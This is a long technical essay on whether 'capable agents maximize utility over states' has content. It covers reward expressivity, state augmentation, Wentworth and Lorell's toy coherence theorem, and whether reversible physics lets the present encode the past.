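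Sets of acceptable policies are harder to handle. In one of Abel and colleagues' examples, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Suppose the floor is so slippery that, under any of the four acceptable policies, the agent might end up on any square. If rewards depend only on the square and the move, a policy is best only if its move is a best move on every square it might reach. So if "always up" and "always right" are both best policies, up and right are both best moves on every square, and a policy that goes up on some squares and right on others is just as good. Recording the agent's first move in the state solves this. A grid of 100 squares then becomes at most 500 states, since the record is one of four directions or "not yet moved". A reward of 1 for each later move that matches the first makes the four acceptable policies the only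 best ones.

State augmentation can also handle the task from the last section, in which an agent must act differently in two states, if the agent passes through both. Bowling and colleagues report that later work by Abel and others does this with a simple procedure for constructing states. Once the second state also records what the agent did in the first, its reward can depend on that action.

The repair fails if the agent visits only one of the two. Suppose a designer wants the agent's choice of room to reveal which door it used, so that someone who sees only the rooms can work out the door. Going to A from the front and B from the side is acceptable, and so is going to B from the front and A from the side. Going to the same room from both doors is not. A coin toss decides which door the agent uses, and each trajectory covers a single visit. Writing f and s for the doors, the acceptable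 policies are worth

½[u(fA) + u(sB)] and ½[u(fB) + u(sA)],

and the unacceptable ones are worth

½[u(fA) + u(sA)] and ½[u(fB) + u(sB)].

The values in each pair add up to half the sum of all four utilities, so the acceptable policies cannot both be worth more than the unacceptable ones. No state built from the history can change this, because the history of a visit doesn't include what the agent would have done if it had used the other door. This limit holds within a single environment, even if the designer knows everything about it.

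A preference can also concern a state that the agent never reaches. In another example from Abel and colleagues, the only acceptable policy takes the second action in the left-hand state and the first action in the right-hand state. But an agent that takes the second action in the left-hand state never reaches the right-hand one. The acceptable policy therefore produces the same trajectories as a policy that takes the second action in both states, and no reward can separate them, however much information the state includes. Bowling and colleagues point out that this task violates their assumption that a preference between policies depends only on the histories the policies produce.

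Such a preference can make sense. An employer may want a guard who would refuse a bribe, even if nobody ever offers one. But the limit holds only when the situation in which the two policies differ never arises. If the process sometimes started in the right-hand state, the policies would produce different trajectories, so a reward could distinguish them.

### Risk and what might have happened

The running total captures any utility function of the total reward, but some attitudes to risk are not utility functions. Value-at-Risk at level 0.5 is the smallest amount that the cost has at least a 0.5 probability of not exceeding, so it is a kind of median. Bäuerle and Ott compare a gamble that costs 0 or 2 with equal probability to a certain cost of 0.5. The gamble's Value-at-Risk is 0, so an agent that minimizes Value-at-Risk gambles. The gamble's Average-Value-at-Risk is 2, because the worse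 half of the possibilities costs 2, so an agent that minimizes Average-Value-at-Risk takes the certain cost.

Both measures violate independence. If we mix each option half and half with a certain cost of 2, the gamble costs 0 with probability 0.25 and 2 with probability 0.75, and the other option costs 0.5 or 2 with equal probability. The gamble's value at risk is now 2 and the other option's is 0.5, so the preference reverses. The average value at risk is 2 for both, so the agent that took the certain cost becomes indifferent. No trajectory utility can represent either preference, so enlarging the state cannot either.

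In a single known environment, though, a larger state can still help find the best policy. Minimizing the expected excess over a fixed threshold is an ordinary expected-utility problem, and so is maximizing the probability that the cost stays within a fixed target. The designer solves the problem for each threshold or target and picks the best result. But the best threshold depends on the probabilities in that environment, so the designer has to find it again for each new environment.

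An agent that minimizes Value-at-Risk illustrates the dependence on the environment. Suppose that in one world it always faces the choice between the gamble and the cost of 0.5. In another world it first tosses a coin, and it faces that choice on heads but incurs a cost of 2 on tails. By the sums above, the agent should gamble in the first world and take the certain cost in the second. Yet the coin can be built into the transition probabilities, so that the agent reaches the choice with the same history of states and actions in both worlds. The best choice still differs, because in the second world tails would have cost 2.

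Agents that dislike variance have the same problem. Bowling and colleagues say that augmenting the state overcomes the difficulty in their gambling example. They are right about the best policy in that environment, because a state that records the first reward lets the agent choose the opposite one next. But augmentation does not capture the preference, which violates independence.

With several objectives, tossing a coin between two policies can be better than following either one, which never happens if an agent maximizes expected utility. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward on the original states can combine several rewards only by adding them up with fixed weights. This rules out, for example, the goal of making the smallest of several expected rewards as large as possible. Suppose one policy always earns 1 unit of safety and no speed, and another earns 1 unit of speed and no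 safety. The smaller expected reward is 0 for each policy, but 0.5 for a coin toss between them. This breaks independence again, so the limit holds even within one environment. If the agent cared instead about the smaller of the two totals it actually ended up with, the coin toss would gain nothing, and adding two running totals to the state would be enough to express the goal as a single reward.

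Some theorists think independence is too strong a requirement for preferences over trajectories. Pitis points out that people often consider what might have happened when they judge an outcome. A person who loses a gamble may mind more if she turned down a sure win to take it. If her history includes that offer, a richer state can take account of it. But her history doesn't include the gamble's odds unless someone told her what they were.

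### What the agent could have done

Skalse and Abate also study modal tasks, which are instructions about what is possible. One example is "you should always be able to return to the start state", which the agent can follow without ever going back. They formalize such tasks with a reward that depends on the transition rules as well as the state and action. For instance, an agent might earn 1 for reaching a goal and lose 1 for entering any state from which it cannot return to the start.

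Skalse and Abate prove that in any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks the policies in the same way as the modal reward. For example, the designer can list the states the agent can't return from and penalize it for entering them. But no single ordinary reward does this in every environment, unless the modal task doesn't really depend on the transition rules. Skalse and Abate think that matching the modal reward in each known environment is not enough, because making the list is laborious and takes detailed knowledge, and the point of reinforcement learning is to set tasks for environments that the designer does not fully know. They suggest that modal instructions could be safer for an agent trained in a simulation and then released into the world. If the simulation makes a danger look less likely than it is, an agent that avoids risky states will have a larger safety margin than one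 that only avoids unsafe states.

Abel and colleagues found a related limit for ordinary tasks. For example, a set of acceptable policies may be expressible in each of several environments, even though no single reward function on the original states expresses it in all of them. A trajectory utility avoids this problem because the formula r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h) contains no transition probabilities, so the same rewards are correct wherever the same histories can occur.

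A trajectory utility can't express a modal task, one that depends on what the agent could do, across environments, because the history may not show what was possible. Suppose that the door to room A locks behind the agent in one building and stays unlocked in another. If the agent walks into the room and sits down in both buildings, the two trajectories are the same, so any state built from them is also the same, even though the agent can't go back in the first building. The designer could add "the door locks" to the state, but this would record a fact about the building rather than the agent's history.

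## The argument that being state-based is relative to a description

The agent in the hall violates memorylessness if its state is just "in the hall", and satisfies it if its state also names the door. It wants the same things and goes to the same rooms under both descriptions, so whether its preference is memoryless depends on which description we use.

### Memoryless relative to what

A state representation is a rule that says which histories count as having led to the same state. Formally, it is a partition, which sorts the histories into groups so that each history belongs to exactly one. "In the hall" puts the front-door and side-door histories in one group, and naming the door puts them in two. A preference is memoryless relative to a representation if, for any two histories h and h′ in the same group and all lotteries L and M over what comes next,

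h·L ≿ h·M if and only if h′·L ≿ h′·M.

According to the relativity thesis, a preference is memoryless or not only relative to a state representation. The same holds for final-state preferences, which rank trajectories only by the state in which they end.

Divisibility works the same way. The number 12 is divisible by 3 but not by 5, and it makes no sense to ask whether 12 is divisible without naming a divisor. Every whole number is divisible by 1, just as every preference is memoryless relative to the representation that gives each history its own group, because any h and h′ in the same group are then the same history. Although both properties are relative, they are objective. Whether 3 divides 12 is not a matter of opinion, and neither is whether the hall agent's preference is memoryless relative to "in the hall".

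Haskell builds the thesis into his definitions by defining a preference on a "state system", which consists of the possible histories, the physical state each one has led to, and a rule for extending a history by one step. The same relativity appears when he divides what a consumer remembers into beliefs and tastes. He has to decide which memories in different physical states count as the same, and he notes that the division holds only relative to that decision.

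### From relativity to emptiness

The relativity thesis does not by itself show that "capable agents maximize utility over states" is an empty claim. The argument needs four premises:

1. A preference is state-based only relative to a state representation.
2. For any behaviour, there is a representation relative to which some state-based preference fits it.
3. Nothing singles out one representation as the right one.
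4. People who make the claim have not chosen a representation themselves.

Unless someone chooses a representation or something else singles one out, the claim that capable agents maximize utility over states can mean only that they do so under some representation. That is true of every behaviour, so the claim rules out nothing.

The argument assumes that some state-based representation fits any behaviour, which requires treating the whole history as the state. This works for every expected-utility preference over trajectories, and Shah's construction gives such a preference for any policy in a single environment. It doesn't work for an agent that dislikes variance, because that preference violates the independence axiom. So, strictly, calling a preference "state-based" rules out nothing beyond what the expected-utility axioms already rule out.

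Most attempts to defend an objective difference between preferring states and preferring histories argue that something singles out one representation of the state. The state could be defined physically, as everything about the world at a given moment, or by the dynamics, as whatever suffices to predict the future. It could also be defined by the differences between outcomes that it is reasonable to care about. A fourth proposal defines the state separately for each preference, as the smallest state relative to which that preference is memoryless. But every expected-utility preference is memoryless relative to some state, so this proposal can't divide preferences into state-based ones and others. It can only compare how much information about the past each preference requires the state to include.

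Limits on memory or complexity challenge the premise that some representation fits any behaviour, because an agent can't use a state that records the entire past if it can't store that state. Finally, a defender of the claim can deny that she has left the representation open, and name one.

### A theorem that needs merging paths

John Wentworth and David Lorell, two AI alignment researchers, took this last course in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, which appeared in August 2024. As we saw, actions in their setting have certain results, and only the state at the final time T has any value. The value of an earlier state is that of the best final state the agent can still reach from it:

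V(S, t) = max V(S′, t + 1),

where S′ ranges over the states that the agent can reach from S in one step. A policy is optimal if it always moves to a next state with the highest V.

Suppose an agent can move to A or to B from each of two states. If its policy chooses A in one state and B in the other, it has an *inconsistent revealed preference* between A and B, where a revealed preference is one that an observer infers from choices. Choosing A is optimal only if V(A) ≥ V(B), and choosing B is optimal only if V(B) ≥ V(A), so the policy can be optimal only if A and B have equal value. The final states that the policy reaches from A and from B must then also have equal value.

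If the policy's choices force X and Y to have equal value, and also Y and Z, then X and Z must have equal value too. The theorem is that a policy is optimal only for uniform values (the same value for every final state) exactly when a chain of such equalities links all the final states. For the converse, Wentworth and Lorell group the final states that are forced to have equal value, then rank the groups so that the policy always chooses the higher-ranked one. This ranking would be impossible if the policy chose A over B in one place, B over C in another and C over A in a third. The definition above doesn't cover such a cycle, because no two of the choices are between the same pair, but Wentworth and Lorell count it as an inconsistency too. They have to, because V(A) ≥ V(B) ≥ V(C) ≥ V(A) makes all three values equal.

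The main example is a policy that never moves, in a process where the agent could move from any state to any other at every step. Someone who can exchange any fruit for any other at no cost, but always keeps the one she has, follows such a policy. She chooses an apple over a pear when she has an apple, and the reverse when she has a pear. If she cares only about which fruit she ends up with, this is optimal only if she likes all fruit equally, and showing this doesn't require anyone to trade with her or take her money.

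The theorem also extends to nearly optimal agents. If no choice a policy makes loses more than ε, and its revealed preference between A and B is inconsistent, then the values of A and B differ by at most ε. The theorem does not extend easily to agents that are uncertain which state they are in, because the proof relies on assigning a value to each earlier state.

The proof requires paths that merge, meaning that both earlier states lead to the same A and the same B, and nothing in the state afterwards shows which of the two the agent came from. The example of the hall comes from a diagram that one commenter drew to make this point, in which the agent's choices reveal inconsistent preferences between the two rooms. The commenter then redrew the diagram so that each room also recorded which door the agent had used. The new diagram had four final states, each reached by only one path, and the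 same policy was optimal when those states were given suitable values. The commenter concluded that paths never merge if states contain their own history, and was told that this was correct.

Another commenter gave the general condition, which is that the process always starts in the same state and no two of its paths ever meet. Its graph is then a tree with only one way to reach each final state, so any path is the best way to reach the state where it ends. Any whole policy can also be made optimal, including what it would do in places the agent never visits. The method is to score each final state as minus the number of times the agent must depart from the policy to get there. From any point in the tree, following the policy adds no departures and any other move adds at least one, so the policy is strictly best everywhere. Making the whole history the state turns every process into a tree,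 so the theorem then excludes no policy.

Even with merging paths, a single run of such a process can't reveal an inconsistency, because a utility function that assigns 1 to the state in which the run ended and 0 to all others makes every move in the run optimal. To find an inconsistency, an observer has to know what the agent does from both doors. This is why the fruit trader's round of swaps counted as a mistake only if we also assumed that she prefers more money to less.

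### Counting the excluded policies

The loss of content is gradual. Suppose the building has n doors and two rooms, A and B, and a policy assigns a room to each door. There are 2ⁿ policies, or 1,024 if n is 10. A strict utility over rooms ranks A above B or B above A, so only two policies fit such a utility, "always A" and "always B". (If ties were allowed, indifference between the rooms would fit every policy.) But all 1,024 policies fit some utility over room and door, because for any policy the utility can assign 1 to the chosen room at each door and 0 to the other.

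Under an intermediate description, the final state might record which of k groups the agent's door belongs to. The utility can then rank the rooms separately for each group, so 2ᵏ policies fit.

| What the final state records | Policies that fit, out of 1,024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The room | 2 | 0.2% |
| The room and the door's colour (two colours) | 4 | 0.4% |
| The room and the door's corridor (five corridors) | 32 | 3.1% |
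| The room and the door | 1,024 | 100% |

What an observer can predict differs in the same way. Suppose she sees the agent enter by a red door and go to room A. If its utility is over rooms, she can predict that it will go to A from the other nine doors. If the state also records colour, she can predict the agent's choice at the other red doors but not at the green ones. If the state records the door, she can predict the agent's choice only at that door, and if it also records the date, she can't predict even that.

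One representation is finer than another if it splits some of the other's states and merges none. Any utility function over the coarser states becomes one over the finer states if we give each finer state the value of the coarser state that contains it. Every option then has the same value as before, so every policy that fits the coarser representation also fits the finer one. The finer representation may also allow policies that the coarser one excludes, as in the table.

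Some descriptions are neither finer nor coarser than each other. If the ten doors come in two colours and lie on two sides of the building, with both colours on both sides, then a utility over room and colour fits four policies, and a utility over room and side fits four policies. The two sets share only "always A" and "always B". Recording both colour and side makes four groups and fits 16 policies, including some that neither description allows.

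Extra assumptions about what agents value can also stop applying when states are described in more detail. If the state contains only fruit and money, the assumption that the trader prefers more money, all else equal, rules out her round of swaps. If the state also includes the number of swaps, all else is no longer equal, so the assumption doesn't apply.

### The traveller who never quite returns

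Ngo reached a similar conclusion by asking what Yudkowsky's claim could mean for behaviour over time. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* considers two definitions of coherent behaviour. In the first, outcomes are world-states, or snapshots of the universe at an instant. Behaviour is then coherent if every choice is the best available under some utility function, where a state's utility is a fixed value for that state plus the expected value of the best course of action from there. The past matters only as evidence about the present and future. In the second, outcomes are world-trajectories, the ways the universe could unfold from beginning to end. Shah's construction shows that no set of observed choices is incoherent under this definition.

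His example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to go back to San Francisco, although she could have stayed put in any of them. Let v(F), v(J) and v(B) be the dollar values of being in the three cities, including whatever each makes possible later. If she always makes the best choice, then

v(J) − 50 ≥ v(F), v(B) − 50 ≥ v(J) and v(F) − 50 ≥ v(B).

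Adding the three inequalities gives −150 ≥ 0, so no values over cities fit her behaviour. Under the trajectory-based definition, she may simply like travelling in circles. Yudkowsky uses such journeys as examples of incoherence, so Ngo infers that he means preferences over states.

But the traveller never returns to exactly the state she left. She is at least slightly older, she has new memories, and the sun has moved. Ngo calls her final state F′ to distinguish it from F. The last inequality then becomes v(F′) − 50 ≥ v(B), which is consistent with the others because v(F′) can be as high as we like. So if states are snapshots of the whole universe, the definition in terms of states rules out no more than the one in terms of trajectories.

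An obvious fix is to leave the agent's memories out of the state, but sometimes memories ought to count. If the state is only a shopper's location, then she wastes her time when she leaves a good shop for a worse one and comes back. But if she went to compare prices, she has learned something useful. Ngo points out that unless memories are part of the state, any trip from a good place to a bad one and back to gather information would count as incoherent.

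In ordinary life we ignore most of these differences. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we take her to be inconsistent, even though she now has an ice cream and a memory of refusing one. We also don't count two outcomes as different just because the static on a television screen differs. Ngo argues that no coherence theorem forbids an agent to care about such differences. The claim that capable agents are coherent has content only if outcomes are classified by the features people find important, excluding those that are spread over time. He thinks the claim then depends on that classification rather than on the mathematics, and that it would be better to talk openly about how goal-directed an agent seems.

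His observation about F′ shows that sufficiently fine states never recur, but coarser ones do, as when the traveller returns to the same city. "Her preferences are memoryless relative to city and money" is a definite claim about her, and her journey shows that it is false. The same claim may well be true of most travellers, but that would be a fact about travellers that the theorems do not establish.

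Alex Turner, another AI alignment researcher, thinks there is a fact about which states are the right ones. He had proved theorems about which states leave an agent the most options, and critics objected that the results depended on how one defined the states. If we treated one state as a million states that only look alike to us, optimal policies would tend to head for it. We could also choose states that unroll the graph into a tree in which every state leaves the agent equally well placed. In *MDPs are not subjective* (an MDP is a Markov decision process), Turner writes that he once accepted this objection but now rejects it, because the agent's implementation and the dynamics of the task determine the model.

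This seems to answer people who invent a million invisible states, but it helps less in deciding whether an agent's preferences are state-based, because a device that remembers the door distinguishes the two ways of reaching room A. If we use the agent's own states, a hall agent that remembers the door until the end has a utility over final states that fits its behaviour. If it chooses a room by the door and then forgets the door, the two paths end in the same state and its behaviour is inconsistent. Whether the agent is coherent would then depend on whether it forgets the door after choosing, even though its choices are the same.

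### Coherence at a distance

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell reply to the emptiness argument that the objection that everything maximizes some utility function usually reflects ignorance of what coherence is about. They exempt Shah, who says he knew the objection was misleading in isolation and used it to make another point. They think coherence is about whether an agent maximizes utility over some specific things, not whether it maximizes any utility function at all. In their theorem, those things are final states, which may be many steps away from the agent's choices.

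They regard the absence of rewards along the way as essential. Otherwise, any policy could be made optimal by rewarding each of its moves enough to outweigh everything that comes later, much as Shah does. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) contains a formal version, in which a deterministic policy becomes the only optimal one. With such rewards, the hall agent doesn't need rooms that record the door. Rewarding the step from the front door into A and the step from the side door into B fits its behaviour even though the paths merge.

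But an agent with rewards like these cares mostly about what it is doing now. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an incoherent agent can be modelled as a utility maximizer only if short-range goals dominate its behaviour. If long-range goals dominate, its choices along the way have to be coherent. A commenter asked whether one could also give value to a state halfway through, perhaps by copying it into all later states. The reply was that the theorem can allow for a few such rewards, but has substantial implications only where there is plenty of reward-free "empty space" between the things the agent cares about.

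They compare this to electric fields. For any field, some arrangement of charges would produce it, so no pattern can be ruled out as an electric field. In a vacuum, the field must obey stricter laws. For example, as many field lines must leave an empty box as enter it, and an observer can check this without knowing where the charges are. On this view, coherence is like the vacuum laws, because it constrains an agent's behaviour in the stretches between the things the agent values.

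The analogy explains how a claim about utility can be true of everything in general and still have content in particular cases. It also shows that the claim depends on the observer knowing that the box is empty. Physicists can often establish this without using the field, but where an agent's concerns lie is exactly what the two sides dispute. A reviewer of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* who often uses it against people who defend irrationality similarly conceded that whether an agent is defeating its own purposes depends on what its goals are about and on its environment.

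Even a goal about the distant future can depend on which door the agent used, because the final state can record it. An agent that cares at time T about having used the front door has a long-range goal in this sense, and the theorem doesn't exclude its behaviour. Distance in space is better at ruling out such behaviour. Suppose that the agent cares only about what is on a table in another city, and can send a prize there from either door. If the prize arrives in the same condition whichever door the agent used, both paths lead to the same state of the table, and sending different prizes from the two doors is inconsistent unless the agent values them equally.

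One critic in the discussion thought that a change of description could turn any short-sighted maximizer into a far-sighted one, and that the argument therefore needed a privileged list of resources. The reply was that the argument needs only a notion of space and time, which is a much weaker assumption. This helps because people who disagree about which features of the world matter can usually agree on where the table is. But they would still have to agree on how finely to describe what is on it. The paths merge if the description covers only the prize, but if it covers the position of every particle on the table, they merge only if the choice of door left no physical trace there.

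## Whether the complete physical present encodes the past

A description that lists only the room the agent is in leaves out which door it used, but a description of every particle in the building might include that information. The floor is slightly warmer where the agent stepped, the air behind it is still moving, and something in its memory or muscles differs according to the route. The complete physical condition of the world at a moment is therefore one candidate for a privileged notion of state, with the advantage that nobody has to decide what to include. But if the laws of physics are reversible, this state also fixes the entire past, so it already encodes the history that a designer would otherwise add through state augmentation.

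### The argument from reversible laws

Dynamics are reversible if two different states never evolve into the same state. Let x be the state of the world at the start, y its state at the end, and F the rule that turns one into the other, so that y = F(x). If F is reversible, it has an inverse, and x = F⁻¹(y). If the laws are also deterministic, x fixes everything that happens between the start and the end. So y fixes the whole trajectory, which we can call G(y). For any trajectory utility u, we can now define

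φ(y) = u(G(y)).

This is a final-state utility, and it gives every trajectory the same number as u. On this account, Grace's traveller, who wanted a few days in Paris, would want the world to end in one of the exact states that follow from them.

Determinism alone would not ensure that the present encodes the past. A rule that sends every state to the same final state is deterministic, but that final state carries no information about which state came before it.

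In classical mechanics, the present state of a simple reversible system fixes its past. If a ball rolling along a frictionless track at 2 metres a second has just reached the 7-metre mark, it passed the 1-metre mark three seconds ago. The calculation needs both position and velocity, because a ball at the 7-metre mark could have come from either direction at any speed. On a real track the ball slows down and stops, and balls that started in different places can all come to rest at 7 metres, so the ball's position and velocity no longer fix its past. But friction passes the ball's motion on to the molecules of the track and the air, and a ball that has rolled further has disturbed more of them. The physicist Hartle notes in *Quantum Pasts and the Utility of History* that anyone who had the positions and velocities of all the molecules in a gas could in principle calculate backwards as easily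 as forwards.

In quantum mechanics the state is a vector, written |ψ⟩. Two states |ψ⟩ and |χ⟩ have an overlap, ⟨ψ|χ⟩, whose size is 1 if they are the same state and 0 if some measurement could distinguish them with certainty. An isolated system evolves by a unitary operator U, which means that a partner operator, U†, undoes it, so that U†U changes nothing. The overlap of the two states after they have evolved is

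⟨ψ|U†U|χ⟩ = ⟨ψ|χ⟩,

which is what it was before. Different states have an overlap smaller than 1, so they can never become the same state.

### Erasing the door

Reversible laws are compatible with people wiping blackboards and forgetting things, as an example with two bits shows. Bit D records the door, with 0 for the front and 1 for the side, and bit E is some part of the surroundings. Resetting D to 0 whatever its value would turn two states into one, so reversible laws do not allow it to happen to D in isolation. They do allow D and E to swap values, which resets D if E starts at 0 and leaves the record of the door in E.

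| D and E before | D and E after |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Every row ends in a different state. If E starts at 0, only the first two rows can occur, and D ends at 0 whichever door the agent used. E now records the door. So a utility over final states still fits the hall agent's behaviour if it assigns 3 to room A with E = 0 and to room B with E = 1, and 0 to the other two combinations. The swap erases D only because E started at 0. If E had started at an unknown value, D would have taken on that value.

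Bennett, in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, applies the same reasoning to computers. A computer and its surroundings together obey reversible laws, but the computer's logical state often does not, because two logical states can have the same successor. When a computer erases a random bit, the entropy (roughly, the disorder) of everything else must therefore rise by at least one bit's worth. As heat at room temperature, one bit's worth is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Bennett also discusses a program with two branches, each reversible, that return to the same first instruction. He argues that the program as a whole is irreversible because the branches merge, and that merging them raises entropy elsewhere by as much as an explicit erasure does. The hall agent's two routes merge in the same way if we describe only the room. Bennett's critics, whose objections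 *Maxwell's Demon* (2026) recounts, dispute where a machine that sorts molecules must raise entropy, but the argument about utility needs only the premise that the whole evolves reversibly.

The trace of the door need not be in any one place. Suppose K is a random bit, and a machine flips D if K is 1 and leaves it alone if K is 0. Neither D nor K alone gives any clue to the door, but together they reveal it. Braunstein and Pati, in *Quantum information cannot be completely hidden in correlations*, prove that an arbitrary quantum state cannot be stored this way, solely in the correlations between two parts of a system. If it vanishes from one part, all of it is in the rest. In a test reported in *Experimental Test of Quantum No-Hiding Theorem* (2010), researchers randomized a quantum bit and recovered the missing state from the helper bits. The theorem covers states that could be any superposition,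 but a yes-or-no fact such as the door can still be stored entirely in correlations. Finding it might therefore mean examining two distant parts of the building together.

### The agent has to be part of the state

The rule F takes the world from start to finish without interference. But in a decision process an agent supplies actions, and the final state may not determine the past even if every action is reversible. Suppose the state is one bit and the actions are "stay" and "flip", each of which sends different states to different states. An agent that starts at 0 and stays ends at 0, and so does an agent that starts at 1 and flips. Even if the agent always starts at 0, flipping twice leads to the same state as staying twice, so no final-state utility equals a trajectory utility that rewards flipping.

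In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd use these two actions to study how much a controller can do. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the controller cannot see it, neither action makes it more predictable. A controller that sees the bit can make it always end at 0 by flipping it only when it is 1. Touchette and Lloyd prove that the extra entropy a controller can remove by observing a system, compared with acting blindly, is at most the information it obtains, which here is one bit. The proof treats the system, the controller and the environment as one closed whole whose entropy stays constant.

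The bit and the controller's memory, written as a pair, start as (0, 0) or (1, 0). When the controller copies the bit into its memory, the pair becomes (0, 0) or (1, 1). The controller then flips the bit if its memory holds 1, and the pair becomes (0, 0) or (0, 1). Both steps are reversible. The bit's original value can now be recovered from the controller's memory but not from the bit itself.

So the argument from reversible laws works only if the state includes the agent. In a footnote to *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo allows that someone might use memory loss to construct a case in which a traveller returns to her earlier state. But if the state covers both her brain and its surroundings, losing the memory only moves the difference from her brain to the surroundings. On Turner's view that the agent's implementation settles which states are the right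 ones, the hall agent's coherence could depend on whether it forgot the door. If the state includes the agent and its surroundings, forgetting the door makes no difference to its coherence.

But if the state includes the agent, and the world is closed and deterministic, each exact state has only one successor, so the agent has no options. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is about states from which an agent could reach either A or B, and no exact state in such a world is like that. Comparing what the agent did with what it might have done means comparing worlds that already differed at the start, perhaps in the agent's own make-up. The function φ can rank such worlds, but no one could infer a preference from a single exact history, because it contains no alternatives.

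### Collapse

Textbook quantum mechanics has a second rule, for measurements, under which the state jumps at random to one of the possible results. The jump isn't reversible. If an electron's spin points left or right, a vertical measurement finds it up or down with equal probability. If the result is up, the electron ends in the same state whichever way it pointed before. If such jumps are real physical events, the exact present does not fix the exact past.

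Spontaneous collapse models treat collapses as real. *Nuclear Physics Mid Term Plan at LNGS* (2025), a research plan for the underground laboratory at Gran Sasso in Italy, describes the two models that physicists discuss most. In the Diósi–Penrose model, which involves gravity, a superposition collapses after a characteristic time that is shorter when an associated energy is larger. Continuous Spontaneous Localization adds a random, non-linear term to the Schrödinger equation. In both models, charged particles jitter as they collapse and should give off faint radiation. Experimenters have looked for this radiation from germanium, and *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT* (2025) reports a search for it with a dark matter detector.

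The germanium experiment at Gran Sasso placed tight limits on the Diósi–Penrose model, but *Spontaneous wave function collapse from non-local gravitational self-energy* (2025) points out that they apply only to versions in which a universal random noise drives the collapse. It proposes a mechanism with no such noise and no radiation. Testing this mechanism would require different experiments, such as interferometry with masses near the Planck mass (about 0.02 milligrams). In 2026, physicists were still discussing whether the Gran Sasso result had excluded the Diósi–Penrose model at all (*Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, 2026). Experiments have not yet settled whether collapse happens. If it does, the argument fails in its exact form.

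Collapse might not make much difference to the hall. In the spin example, the electron loses its earlier spin direction, but the apparatus that prepared it may still show which way it pointed. Collapse models are meant to give large objects definite positions, not to scramble the traces those objects have left. An agent that came in by the front door would probably still be surrounded by traces of having done so after any number of collapses, though the laws would no longer guarantee it.

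### Branches and their records

If collapse never happens, the exact state of the universe contains every outcome. Suppose a quantum coin toss decides which door the agent uses. The full state then includes a branch in which it used the front door and another in which it used the side door. But the agent's preference concerns the door it used in its own branch, so we need to know whether the state of that branch fixes its past.

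Hartle shows that the complete physical present does not encode the past by itself. He takes the present state to be the part of the universe's initial state that agrees with present data. This state alone gives probabilities for the future, but probabilities for the past also require the initial state. For example, if we know that an electron's spin is up, we know everything relevant to later measurements on it, but we can't tell whether its spin used to point left or right unless we know its initial state.

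Decoherence, the process by which a system's surroundings come to reflect what it is doing, compensates for part of the loss. In Hartle's example, about 10¹¹ photons left over from the big bang scatter every second off a millimetre-sized dust grain deep in space. If the grain is in a superposition of two positions a millimetre apart, the scattered photons take only about a nanosecond to reach almost perfectly distinguishable states for the two positions. An agent walking through one of two doors in a lit building scatters far more light than the grain does.

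Gell-Mann and Hartle show in *Strong Decoherence* that decoherence leaves records if the universe began in a single quantum state rather than a statistical mixture of several. Once a set of alternative histories has decohered, the branches have zero overlap with one another, and for each history there is a yes-or-no property of the later state that holds in that history and in no other. Gell-Mann and Hartle call these properties "generalized records" because the proof doesn't show that they last, that they involve anything large, or that any observer could read them.

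Riedel (2025) points out in *Wavefunction branches demand a definition!* that several branches may agree on every macroscopic value at a given moment and still have no overlap, because their surroundings are in different states. In the hall example, the agent that reached room A by the front door and the agent that reached it by the side are in different branches, even if the agents and the rooms look the same. Each later branch descends from only one earlier branch, so the branches form a tree. As we have already seen, Wentworth and Lorell's theorem excludes no policy on a tree.

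Branching may not continue forever. Riedel notes that a finite region with finite energy can hold only a finite number of non-overlapping branches. He leaves open whether it is before, during or after the region's approach to thermal equilibrium that branches stop forming or start to interfere again. *Adaptive Coarse Graining, Environment, Strong Decoherence, and Quasiclassical Realms* (2013) explains that extending a set of histories into the future can undo the decoherence of its past, unless the decoherence is strong enough to keep the records intact.

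The exact present state also supports more than one account of the past. Someone who finds Schrödinger's cat alive can infer with near certainty that the radioactive atom did not decay. Hartle points out that, using a different set of alternatives, she can also infer with certainty that the cat was earlier in a superposition of alive and dead. Each inference is correct, but no single decohering set of histories contains both, so she cannot combine them. The state therefore gives her a definite past only relative to a set of alternatives, and people who hoped that physics would settle the right description still have to choose one.

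### Black holes

Stephen Hawking calculated that a black hole slowly evaporates into radiation that does not depend on what fell in. Suppose someone drops a diary into a black hole, and in another world drops a different diary into an identical one. If both holes evaporate completely and the calculation is exact, the two worlds end up the same. A person who cared which diary she had written would then have a utility function over trajectories that no utility function over final states could match.

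Some physicists had hoped that the missing information lay in correlations between the radiation and the interior of the hole. Braunstein and Pati used their theorem to rule this out. They conclude that either unitarity fails or Hawking's calculation breaks down, even for very large black holes. Much of the later evidence favours unitarity. *Quantum Black Holes and Gauge/Gravity Duality* (2025) explains that the entropy of the radiation keeps rising in Hawking's calculation, but that if the information gets out, the entropy must rise to a maximum and then fall, following the Page curve. More recent calculations recover this curve. But *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) calls the matter heavily debated and inconclusive. It mentions an objection that one important route to the curve works only in theories in which gravity's carrier particle has mass, as well as proposals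 that a tiny remnant of the hole keeps the information.

If black holes destroy information, the argument from reversible laws fails as a general claim. It would still cover preferences about rooms, fruit and journeys, as long as no trace of these things fell into a black hole.

### Escaping light and the missing "now"

Light that bounced off the agent at the front door leaves through a window. A second later it is 300,000 kilometres away, and nothing can catch up with it. Gell-Mann and Hartle similarly picture the records behind decoherence as something like a photon or neutrino that goes off to infinity, unaffected by later events. A state that covers only the building, or only the Earth, therefore lacks some traces of the past. According to Hartle, laboratory systems have the same problem, because the present state of a small system doesn't show which outside measurements have disturbed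 it, or when. Full quantum retrodiction is possible only for a closed system.

This objection refutes the claim for any region smaller than the universe, though not for the universe as a whole. That matters because people who say that an agent cares about states usually mean the states of a limited region, such as a warehouse or the table in another city from the last section. No law of physics makes the state of a table determine how the things on it got there.

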